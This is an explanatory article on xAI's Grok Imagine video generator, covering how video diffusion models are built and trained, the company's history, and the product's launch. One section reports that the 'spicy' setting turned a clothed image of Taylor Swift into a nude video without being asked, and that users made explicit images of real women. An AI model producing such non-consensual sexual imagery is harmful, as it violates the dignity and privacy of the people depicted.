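# Grok Imagine 1.0: xAI's video generation model of February 2026

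## How AI video generators work, and who makes Grok

Grok Imagine 1.0 is an AI model that makes short videos with sound from a written description or a still picture. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, released it on February 2, 2026. Its clips last up to 10 seconds and have a resolution of 720p. People make them with xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its own apps or on the social network X.

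A user can start a clip in two ways. In text-to-video, the user types a prompt describing the clip, and the model generates everything on the screen. In image-to-video, the user also supplies a picture, which becomes the first frame, and the prompt describes what should happen next. An example in xAI's *Video Overview*, a page of its developer documentation, animates a still of a waterfall using a prompt to make the water crash down and to pan out slowly. In version 1.5, a successor to 1.0, text-to-video first generates a still picture and then animates it, according to xAI's *Video Generation*, a later page of the same documentation.

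A 720p video is 720 pixels high and, in the usual widescreen format, 1280 pixels wide. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) advertised native audio, which means that the model generates speech, sound effects and music together with the picture instead of adding them afterwards. The launch post, which TechSpot (2026) reproduced, listed the clip length, the resolution and "dramatically better audio" as new in version 1.0.

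xAI disclosed nothing about the technology underneath, as DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, noted in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. What outsiders know of the general method comes from developers who published theirs, and from one engineer who left xAI and gave a long interview.

### Why the model does not work on pixels

A video is a sequence of still frames, and each frame is a grid of pixels. Each pixel is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The platform fal rents the model to developers, and the sample clip in its listing, *Grok Imagine Video*, runs at 24 frames a second. At that rate, 10 seconds of video is 240 frames, or about 221 million pixels.

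That is far too many for a transformer, the type of neural network behind both chatbots and most current video generators. A transformer relates every element of its input to every other element, an operation called attention, so doubling the elements quadruples the pairs. Ethan He, who helped build Grok Imagine before leaving xAI, said in *Why Video Agent models are next*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that it is impossible to train a transformer on even the million pixels of a single thousand-by-thousand image. He was describing standard practice in the field, with examples from his earlier work on Nvidia's Cosmos video model, and declined to discuss xAI's own methods.

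Developers therefore first train a compressor, in which an encoder shrinks the video to a much smaller grid of numbers and a decoder turns that grid back into pixels. Training adjusts both parts to make the decoded video resemble the original. The generator works entirely in the smaller grid, called the latent space, and the decoder converts its output to pixels at the end.

*Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open video model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives exact ratios: the compressor shrinks the video 8 times in width, 8 times in height and 4 times in time. Compressing in time pays off because neighboring frames are nearly identical. Wan then merges each two-by-two block of positions into one before the transformer sees them. Applied to a 10-second clip from Grok, the arithmetic looks like this:

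| Stage | Width × height × time | Elements | Pairs for attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 1280 × 720 × 240 | 221 million | 49 quadrillion |
| After compression (÷ 256) | 160 × 90 × 60 | 864,000 | 746 billion |
| After merging (÷ 4) | 80 × 45 × 60 | 216,000 | 47 billion |

The number of pairs falls about a millionfold. The amount of data falls by less than the table suggests, because each position in Wan's latent grid holds 16 numbers, while a pixel holds three. The compressed clip contains 1/48 as many numbers as the original, and compression loses some fine detail.

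These are Wan's ratios, and xAI has not published its own. Wan's compressor shrinks the first frame only in width and height, so it can also process a single still picture. Clip lengths are therefore one frame plus a multiple of four. The six-second Grok Imagine sample from fal has 145 frames, one more than 6 × 24, which is a small clue that xAI uses a compressor of this kind. The frame count would fit several other ratios just as well, so we can infer little about the exact design from it.

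Ordinary video files are compressed too, but researchers who tried training on MP4 data found it extremely hard for a model to learn from, according to He. The MP4 format compresses a video as tightly as it can. A trained encoder compresses it less tightly in exchange for a smoother space, where a small change in the numbers tends to make a small change in the picture.

Even in latent space, longer videos take much more computation. *Wan* reports that attention takes up to 95% of training time once the input reaches a million elements. xAI's API, which lets developers' programs send requests to the model, allows clips of 15 seconds instead of 10. At Wan's compression ratios, attention would have to compare 2.25 times as many pairs of elements for the longer clip. This largely explains why generators make clips that last seconds rather than minutes.

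### Diffusion and autoregression

Most video generators work by diffusion: they start from random noise and clean it up step by step. The network learns to do this by practicing on real clips to which the developers have added noise. In the variant that Wan uses, flow matching, each training example is a blend:

blend = t × clean + (1 − t) × noise

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network receives the blend, the value of t and a caption of the clip, and predicts the difference between the clean clip and the noise. Training reduces its squared error.

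For example, if a latent number starts as noise at −0.4 and its clean value is 0.8, it has to move up by 1.2. With perfect predictions, four equal steps take it to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8. Real predictions are far from perfect at the start, when the network has only noise and a prompt, and a vast number of different clips would fit the prompt. Its first guess is roughly an average of those clips. Each step rules out some of them, and Wan typically takes about 50 steps.

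Developers can cut that number with step distillation, in which a second model learns to produce in a few steps what the first produces in many. Nvidia's Cosmos had versions with four and eight steps, as He recalled. Using fewer steps matters for interactive products because each pass through the network adds to the waiting time.

The network uses what it learned from captions to steer the process according to the prompt. The internet is a poor source of captions. For example, a video of mountains might be titled "I'm so happy today". Developers instead have another AI model write detailed descriptions, and train on those.

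A standard diffusion model processes all frames at once, which helps keep a face or a room the same throughout the clip. However, nobody can watch the beginning until the whole clip is done, a drawback that *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026) aims to remove.

An autoregressive model generates a sequence piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a chatbot writes text. *Emu3* (2024) describes a model that makes video purely in this way. Its compressor turns small regions of the picture into codes from a fixed list, and a transformer then predicts the codes one at a time. For example, a ball might roll to the right along a strip of four squares. Frame one is "ball, empty, empty, empty" and frame two is "empty, ball, empty, empty", so for frame three the model should predict "empty", "empty", "ball", "empty". If it wrongly puts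 the ball in the last square, its prediction for frame four will build on that mistake.

*The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of autoregressive video, lists both this build-up of errors and slow generation as weaknesses of the approach. Generating a clip of 216,000 elements one at a time would take 216,000 predictions, whereas Wan makes about 50 passes over the whole clip, though each pass takes much more computation than one prediction. Many recent systems combine the two approaches by using diffusion to generate a chunk of several frames at a time, with each new chunk based on the earlier ones.

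The errors also build up in everyday work. Creators who want a longer film often use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. He said that quality drops after a few rounds, and that a character's voice may change because a single frame contains no sound.

### Why sound makes it harder

Early video generators produced silent clips or left the soundtrack to a second model. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *LTX-2*, the report on an open model from the software company Lightricks, that generating picture and sound one after the other works poorly in either order, because each depends on the other. Speech determines how the lips move, and the look of a room determines how it should echo.

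The difficulty with sound is timing rather than the amount of data. LTX-2 cuts sound into latent pieces of about 1/25 of a second, so a 10-second clip has about 250 of them, compared with 216,000 for the picture at Wan's ratios. *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) defines synchronization as placing each sound at the frame of its visible cause, within some tolerance. The sound of a slamming door therefore needs precise timing, unlike a caption, which can be vague about when things happen. The compressed picture, however, divides time coarsely. With fourfold compression at 24 frames a second, one latent step covers a sixth of a second, or about four pieces of sound.

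LTX-2 deals with this by running two transformers side by side, a large one for the picture (14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) and a smaller one for the sound (5 billion). At every layer, each transformer attends to the other using only position in time, not position on the screen. According to *Talker-T2AV* (2026), open research has converged on paired networks like these, while the designs of the commercial systems remain undisclosed.

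Training data is a further obstacle. Most models that caption pictures and video cannot process audio, He said, and even those that can are bad at describing music in detail. Speech breaks down into words, as text does, but music has no such units.

Commercial systems have nonetheless improved a great deal. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) credits Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 with showing that one model can generate picture and sound together, with natural lip movement. But *SyncReward* (2026), published in October, reports noticeable failures even in the best current systems, after professional annotators rated the synchronization of 80,000 clips from eight models.

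### xAI, Grok and X

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and the company introduced Grok that November. X, formerly Twitter, was a separate company that Musk had bought in 2022. On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired it in a stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. One company then owned both the chatbot and the network where many people used it. Google, OpenAI and Runway offered their video generators as standalone products or through APIs. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* points out that X users can make a video with Grok Imagine and share it in the same place.

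On February 2, 2026, the day Grok Imagine 1.0 was released, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, again for shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, about three times its valuation ten months earlier, and SpaceX at $1 trillion. In May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time in June.

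xAI became SpaceXAI in July. In October, after President Donald Trump had told US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Musk also dropped "AI" and renamed the company SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

Its main competitors in video at the time of version 1.0 were these:

- Google's Veo, which added sound in May 2025 with Veo 3 and had reached version 3.1.
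- OpenAI's Sora, then in its second version, which OpenAI has since shut down.
- Runway, a company that brought out some of the first commercial video generators in 2023 and was now offering Gen-4.5.
- Kling, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou.
- Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Version 2.0 came out in the same month as Grok Imagine 1.0 and, as *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes, takes text, pictures, video and sound together as input.

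## Aurora and the first Grok Imagine, December 2024 to August 2025

### Flux, August 2024

Grok could not make pictures until August 2024, when xAI released Grok-2 to paying users of X. Grok-2 generated images with Flux.1, a model from the German startup Black Forest Labs. The startup's founders had worked on Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, and had raised $31 million, according to heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*. xAI described the arrangement as an experiment. Flux.1 is a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching, according to *Out of the Black Forest*, so it makes still pictures in much the same way as Wan makes videos.

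The feature spread quickly, largely because it blocked little. Posts about Grok peaked at 166,000 on August 15, two days after the announcement, according to figures from the data firm PeakMetrics published by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Goldman (2024) tested the feature's limits in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*. Grok produced images of Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump, but not of Kamala Harris in handcuffs. When asked several times for a nude picture of Taylor Swift, it returned a clothed one each time.

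Four months later xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. xAI gave no reason in its announcement, and heise online asked why it had switched in *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*. One likely motive is control over a popular feature, since a supplier can end the arrangement. Zeff reported in 2026, in *How Black Forest Labs, a 70-person startup based in Germany*, that Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, had recently declined to partner with xAI. Another likely motive is that xAI wanted a single network to handle both text and pictures, which Flux did not offer. The announcement ended with a recruiting pitch for that kind of work.

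### The Aurora release

On Saturday, December 7, 2024, some users found a new entry in Grok's model menu, "Grok 2 + Aurora (beta)". Engadget's *Grok's new 'Aurora' image generator is back* (2024) reported that the entry was gone by Sunday afternoon and the menu listed Flux again. TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little while* reported that Aurora was available for a few hours and that Musk said the release was a mistake. Replying to a user who had posted Aurora pictures, Musk called Aurora "our internal image generation system" and said it was still in beta.

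Outsiders could not yet tell whether Aurora was a new model or a modified Flux. An X employee called it "brand new", and xAI confirmed this in its announcement on Monday, December 9, according to The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024). xAI released Aurora to users in some countries that day and promised it to everyone within a week.

Reports disagree on whether Aurora was free. Tom's Guide's *Grok Aurora image generator is live* said it required an X Premium subscription, while PetaPixel's *Elon Musk's X Rolls Out 'Photorealistic' AI Image Generator to All Users* described it as free. PetaPixel was probably right, because X had opened Grok-2 to non-paying users, with usage limits, a few days earlier.

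### How Aurora makes a picture

xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network trained "to predict the next token from interleaved ...". The company gave no further detail, but these terms have standard meanings.

A token is one item in a sequence. In text it is a word or part of a word. In a picture it is usually a code for a small square of the image, as in Emu3. Interleaving means putting both kinds into the same sequence in the order they occur. For example, if a web page had the caption "a red kite in a blue sky" above a photo, the training sequence would be the caption's tokens, then the photo's tokens from top left to bottom right, then the tokens of the text that follows.

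During training, the network receives the beginning of such a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Its penalty depends on p, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −log p

The penalty is 2.3 points for a probability of 0.1, 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1. To lower the penalty on the kite photo, the network has to learn that the top squares of a picture with "blue sky" in its caption are probably blue. xAI trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet.

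The system uses the same operation to generate a picture. It starts with the user's prompt and adds image tokens one at a time. It picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, which is why the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If each token covered a square 16 pixels wide, a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels would take 64 × 64 = 4,096 predictions.

The same network can also edit images without any extra parts. The user's photo becomes tokens, the instruction follows, and the network continues the sequence with the tokens of a new picture. In xAI's example, the input is a photo of a cat and the instruction asks for anime style.

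The remaining term, mixture of experts, concerns cost. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of the network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several parallel subnetworks, the experts, and adds a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few with the highest scores do any computing. With two active experts, the layer calculates

output = w₁ × E₁(token) + w₂ × E₂(token)

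where E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts and the router sets the weights w₁ and w₂. If there are eight experts in all, each token uses a quarter of their parameters. The developer can therefore build a much larger network without paying for all of it at every step. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects such as faces or lettering, and whatever division of labor exists comes out of training. xAI did not say how many experts Aurora has, or how large it is.

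### What Aurora did well, and what it refused

xAI claimed that Aurora excelled at photorealism and at following instructions precisely. It also listed several things that image models often get wrong: real-world objects, lettering, logos and portraits.

xAI's announcement compared Aurora with Google's Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Ideogram 2.0 and Flux.1 Pro by showing what each produced from the same prompts. It gave no scores, and xAI chose the prompts. Tech.co's *Musk Shows Off X's New AI Aurora Image Generator…with Memes* suggested that xAI may have picked some of them because the competitors struggled with them. In several cases a competitor had refused the request, as when Imagen and DALL-E would not draw Elon Musk. The comparison therefore tested how permissive the models were as well as how well they could draw.

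Reporters who tried Aurora were impressed, with reservations. PetaPixel found that it had trouble with hands and fine details and that its pictures looked slightly uncanny, though some users got photorealistic results. Tom's Guide praised its lettering. Flux, a diffusion model, had also done well on lettering and on following prompts in user ratings collected by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so Aurora's design may not explain its lettering, even though a network that processes text and images in one sequence has direct access to a word's spelling. The design more clearly helped with editing, for which Aurora could use an uploaded photo and an instruction together.

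Aurora refused about as few requests as Flux had. PetaPixel got pictures of Biden dancing ballet with Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping on a date with Boris Johnson, and Mickey Mouse as a dictator. TechCrunch, whose tests Engadget summarized, got an image of a bloodied Trump but found that Aurora would not produce nudity.

### Photo editing and the purchase of Hotshot

xAI had said in December that users would be able to edit their own pictures "soon", and it added the feature in March 2025. A user could upload a photo, describe a change and get back an altered version. Nothing in this process required the photo to be the user's own. In the summer, USA Today interviewed a young woman whose selfies other people had turned into explicit images with Grok. X responded by blocking certain words in requests to alter images, but users found other ways to taunt victims with the chatbot, according to Burga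 (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos*.

Musk had reportedly said in January that xAI would release a video model within a few months. On March 17 the company bought Hotshot, a startup that already had one, for an undisclosed price. Hotshot's founders, Aakash Sastry and John Mullan, had started with AI photo editing in 2023 before turning to video, according to Maginative's *xAI buys Hotshot, a startup working on AI-generated video*. Their small team had built three video models in two years: Hotshot-XL, Hotshot Act One and Hotshot.

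The last of these made clips of up to 10 seconds at 720p. SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the team trained it:

- The training set contained 600 million clips, with captions written by a second neural network that the team built for the purpose.
- The model stored its numbers in a format called bfloat16, which takes 16 bits instead of the usual 32. This halves the memory each number needs, at the price of some precision.
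- Training took four months on several thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips.

xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, Colossus, had 200,000 chips at the time. If "several thousand" means 4,000, Colossus could have supplied the same number of chip-hours in about two and a half days, even without counting the higher speed of newer chips. xAI needed most of that capacity for Grok itself, but the comparison shows what a small video company stood to gain from the deal.

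Hotshot closed its service and gave customers until the end of March to download their videos, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI buys AI video generation startup Hotshot*. Sastry wrote that the team would continue scaling up its work on Colossus. Musk commented, "Cool AI video coming soon!", as quoted in ETCentric's *With Hotshot Purchase, xAI to Bring Generative Video to Grok* (2025).

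It is unclear how much of Hotshot's work ended up in Grok Imagine. Hotshot's model produced 10 seconds of video at 720p, the same length and resolution that xAI advertised for version 1.0 almost a year later. This is weak evidence of a connection, because 720p is a standard format and the first version of Grok Imagine made shorter clips. The purchase did bring xAI people who had collected, captioned and trained on video at scale, and that experience would have been useful even if xAI discarded the old model.

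### Grok Imagine reaches the public

xAI announced Grok Imagine at the end of July 2025. It would make six-second clips with sound, and Burga reported an October release date, with some employees and subscribers already using it. In the event, xAI opened it to a much larger group on August 4. Subscribers to SuperGrok, at $30 a month, and to X's Premium+ tier could use it on iPhones. Musk called this an early beta "optimized for maximum fun".

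Musk promoted the product as an AI version of Vine, a defunct app for six-second videos. Social Media Today objected that it was just another video generator, of a kind Google already offered. Most accounts give the clip length as six seconds, but Cyber Daily's *Grok's new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) gave it as 15. That was probably a mistake, because the sample by Musk that the article described ran for six seconds.

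To make a video, the user typed or spoke a prompt, Grok generated still pictures, and the user picked one to animate. The user could also animate a photo from the phone's gallery instead. The video tool worked only from pictures (ETCentric, *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode*, 2025), so a written prompt could shape a clip only through the still it produced. ETCentric also wrote that xAI had retired Aurora in May, but *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* still names Aurora as Grok's image generator in late December.

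The sound, which consisted of ambient effects and background music, was the weak point. On August 6, Musk wrote that major improvements had made the audio "passable" and that "epic audio" would take a few more weeks, according to LatestLY's *Grok Imagine Usage Growing Around 50% per Day* (2025).

On August 7, three days after the launch, xAI made Grok Imagine free. Some reports described it as free for everyone, but Social Media Today specified that the offer was for users in the United States and for a limited time.

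Musk posted usage figures almost daily:

| Musk's claim | Reported by |
| --- | --- |
| More than 34 million images within two days of the launch | Ticong |
| Usage growing by about 50% a day (August 6) | LatestLY |
| 22 million images on August 7 and more than 44 million on August 8 | The Story Mug |

*From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) gives the first figure, and *Grok Imagine Surges To 44 Million Daily Creations* (The Story Mug, 2025) gives the last. The doubling on August 8 came right after xAI stopped charging, so it is better evidence of the effect of price than of how much people liked the product.

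The totals can also make usage seem higher than it was, because they count still pictures and a single prompt produced many of them. One reporter's test yielded dozens. At 30 pictures per prompt, 44 million pictures would correspond to about 1.5 million prompts, from a smaller number of people. None of the figures shows how many videos users made.

### The "spicy" setting

Before animating a picture, the user chose one of four settings: normal, fun, custom or spicy. Mati Roy, an xAI employee, had written in a post before the launch that the spicy setting "can do nudity". The post later disappeared. Google and OpenAI had built safeguards into their video generators to prevent such material.

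Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, tested the setting by asking for Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival. She did not ask for nudity, and the still pictures showed the singer in a dress. When Weatherbed chose "spicy", the resulting video undressed Swift. BBC News interviewed Weatherbed for *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* but could not verify the results.

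A year earlier, Goldman had asked Grok directly for a nude picture of Swift and got a clothed one. We do not know how xAI's filters worked in either case. But a filter that checked prompts for sexual words would not have caught Weatherbed's, because the nudity came from the setting rather than her words.

Two other outlets got similar results, though not every time. Deadline's attempts to generate a video of the actress Scarlett Johansson sometimes produced a suggestive clip and were sometimes blocked. Gizmodo found that the setting often showed famous women topless or nude but removed little more than men's shirts, even when the prompts were otherwise identical. Some of Gizmodo's videos were blurred or carried a notice that Grok had moderated them. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that users generally found nudity slightly tricky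 to get, but possible. These results suggest that Weatherbed's video was not a fluke.

xAI's own rules prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft a British law against sexual deepfakes, told the BBC that the videos were misogyny "by design". She made two arguments, and the evidence for them differs. One was that the results reflected a bias common in AI technology. That could well explain why the model treated women and men differently, since a model can pick up such a pattern from its training data without anyone intending it. The other was that the company could have prevented the videos and chose not to. Here the moderation notices support her: xAI had a filter that could stop a video after the model had made it, and still released a setting for sexual content that let many through.

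The age checks were weak. Weatherbed only had to enter a date of birth, although a British law that had taken effect at the end of July required sites with explicit images to verify age reliably. The mobile app filled in 2000 as the year of birth by default, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), so a child who accepted the default would have passed as an adult.

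The Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups sent that letter on August 14 to the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and federal prosecutors. They argued that xAI was knowingly helping people make intimate images of others without consent. Laws in 38 states prohibited such images when they were AI-generated. The groups also asked for an investigation under consumer protection and children's privacy law.

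When the groups tested the product on August 11, "spicy" worked only on pictures that Grok had generated, not on photos that users had uploaded. This gave some protection to private individuals, whose likenesses Grok could not normally generate from a name, but little to celebrities, since a user could type a celebrity's name, get a lifelike still and animate it. The groups warned that xAI could remove the restriction at any moment and that a "torrent" of deepfakes would follow. In late December, users began undressing people in photos on a large scale, though mostly by having Grok edit still pictures on X.

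## Building the video model, mid-2025 to version 0.9

### Version 0.9

Two months after the August launch, xAI gave Grok Imagine a new video model, version 0.9. Musk announced it on October 5, 2025, according to The Hans India's *Grok Imagine 0.9 Launched by Elon Musk*, though the copy of his post in Influencer Marketing Hub is dated October 6. xAI followed with two posts on October 7, which the Korean outlet Startup Recipe reproduced. In the first, xAI advertised "massive upgrades from v0.1 in visual quality, motion, audio generation, and more" and said the model was free on all of its products. In the second, it showed a dragon with synchronized sound and promised cinematic clips that needed no editing.

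The August version, v0.1, added background music and ambient effects, while people in version 0.9 clips could talk or sing with matching lip movements. Startup Recipe also reported that fast movement stayed coherent and that the focus could shift during a shot. Rocky (2025), a reviewer, found that the model could make a video from an uploaded picture without a prompt, and described its content restrictions as much looser than those of other generators.

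Two video models with sound came out before version 0.9: Google's Veo 3 in May 2025 and OpenAI's Sora 2 on September 30. Ethan He, the engineer who left xAI and described the work to Latent Space in June 2026, believed that version 0.9 was the first model to generate sound and picture together at a large scale. This is doubtful, and could only be true if "large scale" means free for everyone.

### Three months from nothing

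He had worked at Nvidia until mid-2025 on Cosmos, a family of video models that simulate the physical world and are intended as a foundation for robotics. The project convinced him that video models improve with scale, as language models do, and he moved to xAI because it had more computing power. By his account, xAI was about to start on video and had no infrastructure, data or model. A few engineers then built version 0.9 in three months, compared with about a year for Cosmos.

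Zeeshan Patel, who also came from Nvidia, gave a similar account. In a January 2026 post, part of which LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that he had joined as the new video team's first hire, with the goal of building a state-of-the-art model from scratch in about three months. Patel left after nine months, according to Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk’s xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026), so he had probably started around April 2025. Version 0.9 came out about six months later. Either the team missed its first deadline, or the three months began in the summer, when He arrived.

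"From scratch" also needs qualification. In March, xAI had bought Hotshot, whose team had experience building video models. In the interview, He did not mention Hotshot. Perhaps the new team could not use Hotshot's data, or wanted a different kind, since a model that generates speech needs clips with usable sound. According to He, much of the team's speed came from xAI's existing systems for handling data and running models, so presumably only the video-specific infrastructure was missing.

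He measured progress in iterations, each of which meant getting new data or changing the algorithm, training a model (often a small one), and checking whether it was better than the last. The more iterations the team could complete, the more mistakes it had room to make. In his experience, finding small bugs in the data and training pipelines gave "the biggest boost to the model quality", more than new algorithms did. The engineers had about one meeting a day and spent the rest of their time building.

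The deadline had seemed impossible to him at first. He said the team based its schedule on the minimum number of days that physical limits allowed: how quickly it could acquire videos, how long a training run took, how much extra chips would shorten it, and how long human labelers needed to return their work. Both engineers said Musk was closely involved, and Patel said Musk personally reviewed the team's work.

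### Who led the work

The podcast's introduction calls He "the guy who led it". The podcast's original title, which the news aggregator PulseAugur preserved, was "Ethan He, xAI Grok Imagine Lead". Guodong Zhang, a co-founder of xAI, disputed that label, and the current title omits "Lead". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Zhang himself had overseen xAI's image generation product and that Haotian Liu had worked closely with him.

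In the interview, he claimed a smaller role than the one described in its introduction. He spoke of "a few engineers" building version 0.9, and the only group he said he had led was a small one that later worked on world models, his term for long, interactive video generated in real time. His account is therefore a senior engineer's, which makes it good evidence of how the team worked but weaker evidence of who made the decisions.

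### How to train such a model

Because He would not discuss xAI's own methods, the steps below are common practice in the field, which he called "quite standard". Version 0.9 may well have followed the same general steps, but unless otherwise noted, the details and numbers describe Cosmos or models in general.

The first step is to caption the videos. An AI model writes the captions, but it must first learn from captioned videos, and people have to write the first captions. For Cosmos, Nvidia paid people to do this. They had to list every object, character, interaction and line of dialogue in enough detail that a blind person could picture the video from the description.

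Developers also leave a small share of the training videos without any caption, which He said helps the model generalize. This practice has a second use in classifier-free guidance, a common technique that one of the hosts mentioned. At each denoising step, the system makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without + s × (with − without)

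For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for some number without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and the developer sets s to 3, the system uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The clip then follows the prompt more closely, but each step requires a second pass through the network.

The next step is to train the compressor that turns pixels into latent space. He gave the example of a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which the encoder might turn into 16 or 48 numbers. The patch starts as 768 numbers (256 pixels times three colors), so this shrinks the data 48-fold or 16-fold. The generator also has to be able to learn from the latent space. As an extreme case, he described shuffling an image's pixels into a long list, which requires no training and loses nothing, but the result would be extremely hard for a generator to learn from.

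Compressing in time involves a different tradeoff. With fourfold compression, the model has to produce four frames at once, or a sixth of a second of video. This makes no difference to someone waiting for a finished clip, but an interactive character has to respond within about 200 milliseconds to feel natural, by He's estimate, and the four frames alone take up 167 of them.

### Pictures before video

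Developers then train a model to make still pictures before extending it to video. They start with pictures because a diffusion model learns what words mean only from its captioned examples, and pictures provide more examples for the same money. With Wan's compression ratios, a 10-second clip takes up as much latent data as 60 still pictures of the same size, so a developer who can afford to process ten million such clips could instead process 600 million pictures, each with its own caption. He said that a model trained on only ten million or so videos might not see enough language to understand what users want.

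Once the model can turn noise into good pictures, the developers then train it on videos, so that it only has to learn how things move.

Captions should also describe sound well enough for a deaf person to work out how the music sounds. AI models are bad at describing music, so developers have to get these descriptions from human labor and synthetic data. The hosts disputed He's view that speech, unlike music, breaks down into words, arguing that tone and hesitation matter too. He conceded that this was only "largely" true.

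Captions also do not teach the model when each sound should occur. He said the solution lies in how developers design the model to be aware of time, but did not explain how xAI had done it.

### Step distillation

A model trained this way is slow. He said that flow matching, the method Wan uses, usually takes about 100 denoising steps, and that older diffusion models usually take up to 1,000. The biggest gain in speed comes from step distillation, in which a student model learns to take fewer steps than its teacher, the original model.

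In the simplest version, both start from the same noise and the same prompt. Suppose that ten of the teacher's steps move a particular latent number from −0.40 to −0.25. The student receives −0.40 and has to predict the whole move of +0.15 at once. Training reduces its squared error:

penalty = (student after 1 step − teacher after 10 steps)²

After training on enough examples, the student needs 10 steps where the teacher needs 100. If developers cut that to four, as they did with Cosmos, each clip takes a 25th as many steps as the teacher needs. A simpler version of Cosmos, which turns one image into another, needs only one step.

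The teacher cannot simply take bigger steps, because its first prediction is a rough average of possible clips, and one giant step toward it would produce a blur. The student's task is easier because the teacher is a model of fixed size and, as He explained, its output is much simpler than everything on the internet. A given patch of noise also usually leads the teacher to one particular clip, so the student has nothing to average over.

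Developers combine several variants of this method. A consistency model learns to jump from any point on the teacher's path directly to the end. If x₁ and x₂ are two points on the same path, at times t₁ and t₂, the model f should give the same clip for both:

f(x₁, t₁) = f(x₂, t₂)

Another variant, distribution matching, trains the student to produce the same range of results as the teacher without copying its individual paths. Many developers add a technique from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. A second network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and the student is trained to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. This is easier than ordinary training, which requires the model to reconstruct one specific picture from noise. The technique also keeps the student's few-step results sharp, because the second network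 can easily identify a blurred average as generated.

### Rewriting the prompt

A video model trained on exhaustive captions follows a short prompt literally. If the user types "a cat", the model may show a motionless cat on a white background, since the prompt mentions neither a setting nor any movement. Developers therefore first use a language model to expand the prompt into the kind of description the video model was trained on.

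He remembered asking Cosmos for a happy sheep and getting something that looked like crude computer graphics. When a language model rewrote the prompt, the result was beautiful, even though Nvidia had not trained the two models together. The language model was larger than the Cosmos video model, which had only 7 billion parameters. Some summaries of the interview attribute that number to Grok Imagine, but xAI has not published the size of its model.

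From such cases He concluded that most recent progress in video generation comes from better language models rather than better video models. One of the hosts called this an extreme view and thought that both were still necessary. The sheep example is good evidence that rewriting helps, but it doesn't show how much of the progress since then has come from rewriting. He was convinced enough to change fields, and left xAI partly to do research on language models.

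### Longer clips and reference pictures

After version 0.9, He moved on to two features of Grok Imagine. The first was video extension, which continues an existing clip. He recalled that Google's Veo 3 continued from about the last second of a clip. This worked slightly better than creators' trick of starting a new clip from the last frame, but quality still dropped after a few extensions. He said Grok's version used all the previous footage, including who was speaking and which objects had appeared.

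The difficulty is the amount of data. Five seconds of video took 50,000 or 60,000 tokens in Cosmos, so 50 seconds would take more than half a million. With ten times as many tokens, attention has to process a hundred times as many pairs of tokens. He estimated that a long history could take a few million tokens if developers included everything, but did not explain how xAI avoided this.

He did describe a method from other researchers, FramePack, which keeps the most recent second in full and shrinks older footage more and more. For example, if the last second takes up L tokens and each earlier second half as many as the one after it, the total is

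L + L/2 + L/4 + L/8 + … < 2L

however long the video becomes. The drawback is that a fixed rule shrinks old footage whether or not it matters. A character who appears in the first scene and returns in the last would be reduced to a few tokens in between.

The second feature, reference images, partly gets around this. A user can supply up to seven pictures of people, objects or places, and the model carries them over into the new clip. To bring a character back in the last scene, the model needs one picture of them instead of the whole film so far. One of the hosts called this cheating and asked what would happen with 100 references. The guest agreed that it was an intermediate solution, and hoped that models would eventually look back through a film and choose the relevant moments themselves.

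### What the data costs

The hosts asked what it costs to train a large video model. He answered with a rough calculation for an imaginary collection of a billion videos of five megabytes each, and one of the hosts looked up Amazon's cloud prices as they talked:

| Item | Estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the videos | 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) | He |
| Size including the compressed versions | tens of petabytes | He |
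| Storing 5 petabytes | $100,000 a month | Host |
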